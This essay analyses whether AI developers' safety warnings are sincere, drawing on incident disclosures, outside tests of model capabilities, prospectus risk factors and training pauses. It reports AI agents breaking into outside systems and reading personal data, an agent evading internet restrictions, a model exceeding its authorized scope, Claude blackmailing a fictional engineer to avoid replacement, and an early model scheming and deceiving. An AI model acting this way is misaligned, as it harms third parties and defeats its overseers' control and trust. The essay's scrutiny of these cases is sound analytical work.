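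A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also investigating the industry. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, in which case that admission can't have caused it.

Anthropic faced questions despite disclosing promptly. It published its three incidents six days after finding them and received a letter from Congress the same day OpenAI did. Its October disclosure was also fairly quick, but it provoked the White House's demand, and Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, told the company to be fully transparent at once. Google's test took place in May and was not publicly known in August, so nobody in Congress was writing to Google about it. An executive might conclude from these cases that disclosure mainly attracts attention.

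But Albanese complained about the breach, and then separately about how long OpenAI took to report it and how it did so. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". Kwon had to fly to Sydney to apologize for both the delay and the breach. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim the same day, and the victim's chief executive praised its cooperation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as saying that he saw "no malicious intent", although that attack did far more damage than the one in Australia.

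Those who disclosed failures promptly therefore seem to have fared somewhat better with the victims, but little better with lawmakers. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases that differ in other ways. For example, a foreign government's national health insurer will complain more loudly than a technology company that works with OpenAI every day.

### How much may still be missing

The table of incidents can't show how often companies hide failures, because it omits any they hid successfully. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but the public knows the names of only a few. The victims know about most of these incidents and may prefer to keep them private.

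Developers may not know the full number either. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A developer that spends nothing on searching will have fewer incidents to report, so a long list may reflect diligence. Google's and Meta's short entries in the table don't show that their models behave better.

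Reports from victims would be of limited help. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia didn't, and neither did the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach. Four cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice an intrusion, but they suggest that many never find out.

Reports from victims would be more useful if an auditor could compare them with the developer's logs. Suppose an auditor finds 40 incidents in the logs, victims independently report 20, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The auditor has found half of the incidents that victims reported. If the auditor also found half of the incidents that victims didn't report, the total would be 80. The two lists together cover 50 incidents, so about 30 would be on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The real total would probably be higher, because a dramatic break-in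 is more likely than a quiet one to be on both lists.

An auditor could do this only with complete logs, including those from before the company knew anything was wrong. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September, promising to hire independent external auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary and fills a single page. In early December the companies agreed to appoint the auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If the auditors may see only the periods that a company selects, as was the case for METR and Redwood Research in July, they cannot find what the company left out.

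Parliaments can also force governments to release records. Australians know about the unread email and the official's wish for silence because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the government released them on 23 November. In 2027, California will start publishing yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report under SB 53, but without company names. The law defines incidents narrowly, so the summaries may omit most of those described here.

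## Developers' warnings compared with outside tests

Outsiders can check some warnings without seeing a company's logs, by measuring what its models can do. A sincere developer should sometimes overstate risks and sometimes understate them. If a developer systematically exaggerates, its warnings should be stronger than independent measurements justify, and if it conceals risks, they should be weaker.

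This test works only for warnings specific enough to measure, which excludes the claim that AI might kill everyone. It also needs many cases, and few exist. If honest mistakes are as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it, four mistaken warnings will all be overstatements one time in 16 by chance. Independent experts may make the same mistake as a developer, so we also need to know what they expected.

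### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam. Amodei and Clark, then both at OpenAI, and their co-authors called the decision an experiment, said they weren't sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

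Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses this accusation. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of news stories about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, but a month later it announced a for-profit arm that needed investors, so it stood to benefit from the attention.

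OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages between February and November, starting with a version about a twelfth of the full size. Between stages, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

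GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI feared, but OpenAI found hardly any sign that people were using it that way. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse who seemed to lack the skill to carry it out. They attributed these people's interest to media coverage of GPT-2's announcement. They concluded that threats from less skilled users were "not as immediate as we previously thought", though they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

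The warning was therefore too strong in the short term, unless withholding the model prevented the misuse. Withholding it probably doesn't fully explain the lack of misuse, because anyone could already use the smaller versions and several groups could build the full one. OpenAI published the evidence against its own warning, as we would expect of a sincere developer, but by then this also helped it justify releasing the model. OpenAI was wrong mostly about the timing of the danger, since later language models did make spam and fake articles much cheaper to produce.

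### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written two in several hundred attempts.

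*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named this skill as a main reason for restricting the model. The announcement also predicted that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" (quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

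Outsiders could not check most of these claims at first because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its fingerprint to verify that Anthropic hasn't altered it since April. The fingerprints make it harder for Anthropic to invent evidence later but don't show that a flaw is serious. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89%.

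A member of Project Glasswing told the Washington Examiner that some of Anthropic's public statements were "exaggerated" and that Mythos was just better at coding than earlier models (*Security expert*, 2026). The newspaper doesn't name him, and Glasswing's members include Anthropic's rivals. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a milder criticism in a signed letter, which said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The letter asked the government to lift restrictions on the models, so the signers had a reason to play down the danger.

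The best independent test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the testers had given the model access to the network, no staff were defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

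In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, as had the earlier Mythos Preview. This supports critics who said Mythos was not unique, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe.

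Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers an explanation for part of this disagreement. Glasswing members received a stronger version of Mythos than the one used in some early comparisons with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and found that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI did not run these tests itself, and some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

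These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits a flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search.

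The security startup AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by contrast, considers the discovery of unknown flaws the model's most important advance.

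The strongest claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, who said on 11 June that within hours it had broken into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner gave the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) as his source. An anonymous US official later told Finley that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified some flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so outsiders can't verify either account.

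The table compares Anthropic's main claims with the evidence from outside its own research team.

| Anthropic's claim | Outside evidence | Who arranged or paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It can carry out attacks by itself** | AISI's simulated networks | The British government, with access from Anthropic | Confirmed for weakly defended networks, not tested against active defenders |
| **It is much better at writing exploits** | Epoch AI's combined index | Epoch AI, partly using developers' own scores | Confirmed |
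| **It is much better at finding flaws** | Partners' reports, curl's results, counts of recorded flaws | Anthropic funded the partners' access | It finds real flaws, but the size of the advance is unclear |
| **It has found thousands of serious flaws** | 198 reviewed reports, and a later count of over 10,000 by Anthropic and its partners | Anthropic and its partners | Partly confirmed |
| **People without security training can get working exploits from it** | None beyond the experience of Anthropic's own engineers | Anthropic | Not independently tested |

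Anthropic may have overstated how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, but the phrase "pure hype" in the Washington Examiner's headline is wrong. None of these tests measured whether a general release would have had severe consequences.

### Biological weapons

Warnings about biological weapons are harder to check because nobody can ethically run the full experiment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In Anthropic's own small trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people using only the internet.

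Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI would also help beginners in a laboratory. In summer 2025, they gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to learn tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) without it.

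Independent experts had expected AI to help more. In a related survey, subject specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, compared with 12% of the other group. So if developers overestimated how much AI would help novices in 2025, so did many people who weren't selling models. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the developers exaggerated deliberately.

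The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, either. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with Anthropic's cautious statement, but not with a claim that AI made novices ten times as likely to succeed.

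Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and most of the other models were older. All the models were more than a year old when Amodei published his November 2026 essay. Better models might avoid some of the errors that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences.

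The participants were also beginners, who may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Of those with AI access, 40% never gave the model a picture of their work. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model. The trial is therefore weak evidence for or against warnings that newer models could help skilled or well-funded groups.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by several large AI developers, was one of the trial's funders, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the design. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance. A company that only wanted to frighten lawmakers would have had little reason to support a trial that might show its models didn't help novices, though a company trying to avoid regulation might have welcomed that result.

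### The blackmail test and the timing of launches

Critics also argue that developers publish alarming findings when they have a product to sell. The best-known example comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in tests. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values.

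The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", could have led someone who read nothing else to think that Claude had threatened a real person. Anthropic explained in the system card that the engineer was fictional, that Claude had been told to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and that the scenario left it little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more options, Claude strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers by email. The 84% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic stated the conditions accurately, though it could probably have predicted that the blackmail finding would make the news.

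The timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive, because developers publish system cards at release so that users can learn about a model's risks when they start using it. California's SB 53 also now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Suppose a company releases six models a year, each with one alarming finding in its system card, and publishes two other alarming studies on unrelated dates. Three-quarters of its alarming findings would appear on launch days, even if it timed none for publicity.

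Studies that a company can publish at any time are better evidence of whether it times its warnings to launches. In June 2025, about a month after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In a similar scenario, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Anthropic wasn't launching a model that day, which counts against the idea that it saves such findings for launches. But the study also helped Anthropic by showing that its competitors' models had the same problem.

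How prominently a company presents a danger may reveal more than the date does. Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 4 emphasized the model's ability to write code and left the blackmail test to the system card. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic centered the announcement on the danger and made a video about it, so it is more reasonable to suspect advertising in that case. However, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without putting the model on sale. Anthropic could not have expected immediate sales to the public, though the attention may have impressed the investors who bought its shares seven months later.

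### Dangers that developers underestimated

Developers have also made claims that turned out too reassuring. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but a month later Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was very good at exploiting flaws, so the earlier statement was a poor guide to the near future.

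AISI underestimated progress too. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI doesn't sell models, so its mistake suggests that a developer could also underestimate progress without trying to hide it.

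Other cases involve the behaviour of a company's own models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on other tests and favourable user ratings when it decided to release the update. It withdrew the update within days. The staff who let OpenAI's cybersecurity test continue before the Hugging Face attack also underestimated the danger.

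Outsiders sometimes think a model is more dangerous than its developer does, though they are not clearly right. According to Finley, Anthropic thought the security concern behind the government's short-lived restrictions of June 2026 didn't justify them.

In these few cases, developers tended to overestimate what other people would do with their models and underestimate how badly the models would behave under the developers' own control. This pattern would appear if companies preferred discussing other people's misuse to discussing their own failures, but also if they were honest and understood spam and viruses better than the behaviour of their new models. The blackmail test is an exception, because Anthropic published an alarming result about its own model before anyone outside the company had reported such behaviour in ordinary use.

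Even a developer whose warnings are consistently accurate may have selfish reasons for making them. Anthropic had given AISI and dozens of Glasswing members access to Mythos Preview, so it could expect them to expose any obvious exaggeration, whatever it hoped to gain from the announcement. Conversely, OpenAI may have sincerely believed the prediction in its GPT-2 warning, which turned out to be premature. Lawmakers can use a developer's record to judge how far to rely on its next measurable claim, but not to determine why the developer is making it.

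## What warnings cost developers and what they gained

An executive risks little by exaggerating the dangers of AI in an essay or an interview, but a false statement in a prospectus can cost a company far more. People who buy newly issued shares in the United States can sue the company over material misstatements and omissions, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic had to describe the dangers of AI under that rule in the S-1 it made public on 26 October 2026.

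### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers readers to the risk factors section, which starts on page 26. That section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to an Associated Press article carried by Mint. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, devoted 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages to risk factors.

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged this concern even "within our organization". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives,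 and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Liability discourages false reassurance. If Anthropic had told investors that its models were safe and one then caused a disaster, shareholders would quote that statement in court. But nobody is likely to sue a company for listing a danger that never materializes. Suppose a company's lawyers think a danger has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, and that having left it out would then cost $10 billion in damages. Leaving it out has an expected cost of $10 million, while adding a paragraph about it costs almost nothing unless it frightens buyers away. The lawyers would add the paragraph even if every executive thought the danger far-fetched. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use the risk sections of these filings to prevent shareholder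 lawsuits.

The length of the section is therefore weak evidence of fear. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares how many words technology companies wrote about risk factors when they went public. Anthropic wrote 69,800 and Meta 15,600, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't known for fears about human extinction, wrote 50,400. The regulator's staff may also have asked Anthropic to add some of its text. The public filing contained more about risks than a confidential draft that Reuters had seen, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff may ask a company to expand its discussion of risks before it files publicly. However, companies also add risks on their own initiative.

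Extinction isn't a standard item, however. The AI risks that Observer found in the filings of Meta and Microsoft in 2024 were things like misinformation, copyright claims and biased data. Anthropic's lawyers had less choice, because Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Once a chief executive has said that, not mentioning the danger in the prospectus looks like an omission. The warning in the S-1 is therefore partly a legal consequence of his earlier warnings, and we shouldn't count it as separate evidence that he believes them.

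In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic sounded calmer when addressing investors than Amodei does in his essays. This counts against the theory that the company advertises danger to attract investors, since the prospectus was the obvious place to do so. But the filing's sentence about humanity uses the word "could", which is equally accurate for a risk of 20% and a risk of one in a million, so the sentence is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's executives are.

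Anthropic's account of its past failures is more informative. A risk factor can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet on roughly those grounds, over a security flaw that Google had found and not disclosed. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to include its failures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that four models reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read someone's personal data. The newspaper describes these incidents as previously undisclosed, but they resemble the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, so it is unclear how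 much was new.

Anthropic also listed regulation as a threat. It wrote that a serious incident at any frontier developer could provoke "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". This is very weak evidence against the charge that it wants regulation in order to shut out rivals, because nearly every company lists regulation as a risk, and one that expected to profit from new rules would be unlikely to say so in a public document.

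### Pauses and withheld models

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed themselves down in 2026. As explained earlier, slowing down is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't share the fear would have had to give up too much to do it. The table therefore lists what each company gave up and what other reasons it had for slowing down. OpenAI's August dates come from its own account, *Path to Astra*, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

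| Act | What the company gave up | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June** | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Mythos may have been expensive to run when computing power was scarce |
| **OpenAI pauses some training, August** | Two weeks of training aimed at deployment, and a later start for its largest run | Another break-in would have brought more lawsuits and inquiries |
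| **Anthropic stops outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training, August** | Several weeks of that work | It had just found that Claude had broken into three organizations |
| **OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September** | Work on those models until it had better safeguards | An agent had just evaded its internet restrictions |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | A launch planned for October | Customers might have sued over a model that exceeded its instructions |
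| **Anthropic delays its next model, November to January** | At least six weeks | Thieves could copy its most valuable asset |

OpenAI's pauses followed failures that had already brought it legal trouble. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If OpenAI had released the model after the Hugging Face attack, it would have had a poor defence in court, because it could no longer claim that it hadn't known of the danger. Even executives who thought extinction was nonsense would probably have held the model back, especially since they could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes unauthorized behaviour seriously as a business problem, but much weaker evidence of Altman's views on extinction.

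Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months. Amodei wrote on X in October, in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 during those months, so Anthropic probably did lose some of its lead. We don't know how much it would have lost anyway. Its S-1 described computing power as expensive and in high demand. If Anthropic didn't have enough to offer Mythos to everyone, it would have had to limit access regardless, and its decision to do so gave up less than Amodei implies.

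The cost of the delay he described on 30 November is easier to estimate, because Anthropic had just published its accounts. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. If the next model would add $20 billion a year, or two months of growth at that pace, launching it six weeks late would lose about $2.3 billion in sales. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter, this is roughly $250 million in profit. The loss would be greater if customers went to OpenAI and didn't return, and smaller if Anthropic could make up the time later.

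EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. Starting later mostly postpones computing expenses, so a delay mainly hurts a developer's position against its competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If so, six weeks in late 2026 brought as much progress as about 12 weeks a year earlier, within a range of eight to 18.

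Anthropic used the time partly to move staff. It had already transferred dozens of people from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This second group is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, though a larger share of the few who train models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse. A company unconcerned about extinction would also have reasons to do much of this work. In the S-1, Anthropic explained the delay as protection against theft of its model weights, and its business depends on nobody else having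 them. Amodei gave improving the model's alignment equal prominence only in the November essay.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. An embedded evaluator could check both the old schedule and the new one, which would answer most of this objection. The blogger also points out that the company kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares, so the delay hurts only later sales.

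Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45. The company had about 13 billion shares, not counting options and similar claims, so the rise added roughly $190 billion to their value. If 2% of that was a response to the essay, it gained shareholders $3.8 billion, more than the lost sales estimated above. But as Tech Trenches acknowledges, MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's price change isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

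Amodei couldn't have known how the share price would respond. The company had decided on a delay of more than a month before it told investors, on 26 October, that the delay might hurt the business. The hope of good publicity explains the essay better than it explains the delay.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to match its safeguards to the danger of its models and to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

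The company had already retreated from a 2023 promise to define the fourth of its safety levels before it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had described in general terms the capabilities that would put a model at the fourth level, but had not given the detailed warning signs it originally promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published the changes, but a reader had to open a marked-up PDF to find this one.

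A company can sincerely believe that pausing alone is useless. If one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue, the world may be no safer and the careful one loses its influence. Amodei reasons similarly when he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, though Mowshowitz thinks he never explains how the company would find that out. But Anthropic could just as easily have believed in 2023 that rivals would carry on. At that time, its promise to pause earned it a reputation for caution and required no sacrifice, because its models were far from dangerous. Anthropic kept that benefit for more than two years, then dropped the promise as it came closer to having to act on it.

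A strategic company would behave like this, and so would a sincere one that had promised too much. A promise to pause under future conditions is weak evidence of sincerity when the company can rewrite those conditions. The November delay is stronger evidence because Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors, though it had no obligation to do so. But Anthropic also decides for itself when the delay ends.

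### When the government took the models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department's short-lived export-control order, described earlier, took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline within weeks of their release. Anthropic thought the security concern behind the order didn't justify the restriction.

Anthropic's warnings may well have made the order easier to issue. The company had spent two months telling governments that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. In its 9 June system card for the new models, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Officials who wanted to restrict the models could quote Anthropic. But intelligence agencies had also tested Mythos themselves, and a government that knew it could find flaws in classified systems had reason to worry without Amodei's warnings.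 If those tests would have led to the order anyway, the warnings only made it easier for officials to defend.

The cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or nearly $900 million a week. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that and were unavailable for three weeks, Anthropic would have lost about $270 million, assuming none of those customers switched to an older Claude model. Most of them probably could have switched, which would have reduced the loss. A bank or hospital that had rebuilt its software around Fable 5 may have worried more about whether officials would switch it off again.

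The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was trying to attract investors and had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who thinks the company uses warnings to burden its competitors has to explain why it gave officials such useful evidence against its own newest products. Most likely, it either believed the warnings or misjudged how the government would respond. A cynical company could also make that mistake, so the order doesn't prove that Anthropic was sincere, but it does show that publicizing a danger can hurt the company that does it.

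### Investors, customers and access

Anthropic's warnings did not visibly damage its standing with investors when it sold shares in November. The company charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company and its selling shareholders raised $81.3 billion from the public, and that a private sale brought in another $26 billion. According to NDTV Profit, investors reportedly asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the price opened 34% higher on the first day and finished up 17%. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion.

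The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year also grew, from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026. Many of them use Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The company presents its caution as a reason for businesses to trust it, but we can't tell from these figures how many customers agreed, how many just wanted the best programming tool, and how many had never read anything by Amodei.

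We can't credit his warnings with these gains without knowing how Anthropic would have fared without them. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June with far fewer pages about risk, and Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies under Jensen Huang, who compared AI to microwaves. So AI businesses can attract investors without warning of extinction. OpenAI would be a closer comparison, but Altman issues warnings too. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which Anthropic showed half of its prospective customers a sales pitch that stressed catastrophic risk and the other half one that didn't, then compared how many signed.

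Claims that the warnings did harm have the same problem. Yeni Şafak reports that investors' estimate of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion before the sale. During that period, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. But quarterly revenue growth also dropped from 145% to 45%, competitors cut their prices, and the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October.

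Tech Trenches sees a pattern in the dates. Three days after Anthropic's confidential filing in June, Jack Clark co-wrote a warning about AI that builds itself. Amodei's September essay came ten days before the release of a new model, and his November essay came 11 days after the listing. The blogger admits he can't prove anyone planned this. A company as busy as Anthropic would produce many such coincidences. If it had 12 launches and financing events a year, spread at random, any given day would have about a 54% chance of falling within 11 days of at least one, and three unrelated essays would all do so about 16% of the time. That is uncommon enough to justify some suspicion, but the blogger chose which essays to count, which weakens the evidence.

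Warning about AI hasn't won Anthropic reliable support in government. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The refusal was expensive, though it wasn't a warning about extinction, and a company looking mainly for political favours would have given way. Anthropic still signed the White House accord that month with its competitors, so the dispute hadn't shut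 it out entirely.

Anthropic's warnings have also led sympathetic critics to hold it to a higher standard. Nolan reports that days before the share sale, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz concludes from his close reading of the S-1 that building AI this way is Anthropic's core business plan. Because Anthropic says it might help end the world, it has to explain why it continues, which Huang does not have to do.

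### How warnings change opinion

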